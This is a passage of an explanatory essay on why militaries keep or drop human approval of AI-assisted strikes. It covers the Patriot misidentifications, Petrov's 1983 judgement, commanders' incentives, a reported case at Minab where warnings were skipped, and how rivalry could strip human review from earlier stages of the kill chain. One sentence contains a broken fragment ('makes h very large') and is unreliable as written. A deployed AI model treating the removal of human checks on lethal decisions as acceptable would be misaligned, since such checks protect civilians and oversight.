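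Officers have their own reasons to want people in charge. A weapon that misidentifies its target may kill their own troops, as the Patriot did. Commanders answer for what their forces do, and an unplanned strike could draw another country into a war. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of American nuclear missiles was false. The chance of catching an error on that scale makes h very large. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, although their countries were competing fiercely in AI.

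This argument is persuasive for decisions that could start or widen a war, but weaker for the thousandth strike of an air campaign. A captain who chooses when and where to put a ship's guns on automatic may still feel entirely in command. Commanders can keep this kind of control even when nobody examines individual targets.

Commanders have a stronger interest in checks that protect the mission and friendly troops than in checks that mostly protect people outside the army, such as whether a building has become a school. Similarly, a careful review of an insurance claim mostly protects the patient rather than the insurer. At Minab, senior commanders had control and reportedly used it to skip the warnings. Armies do lose support at home and among allies when they kill civilians, but much later, and a government can delay that loss further by withholding its findings.

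Human approval will therefore probably last longest for planned strikes on fixed sites, where it adds little delay. The main danger there is that officers approve whatever the software lists. Militaries have already removed human approval from the last seconds of missile defence and are removing it from the last seconds of drone attacks. Iran and the United States were not well matched, but in a long war between armies that are, rivalry could lead them to remove approval from earlier stages of the kill chain too. If one side then stopped requiring approval and began to win, the other might have only weeks to decide whether to copy it, with no reliable way to tell whether removing the reviewers was the reason.
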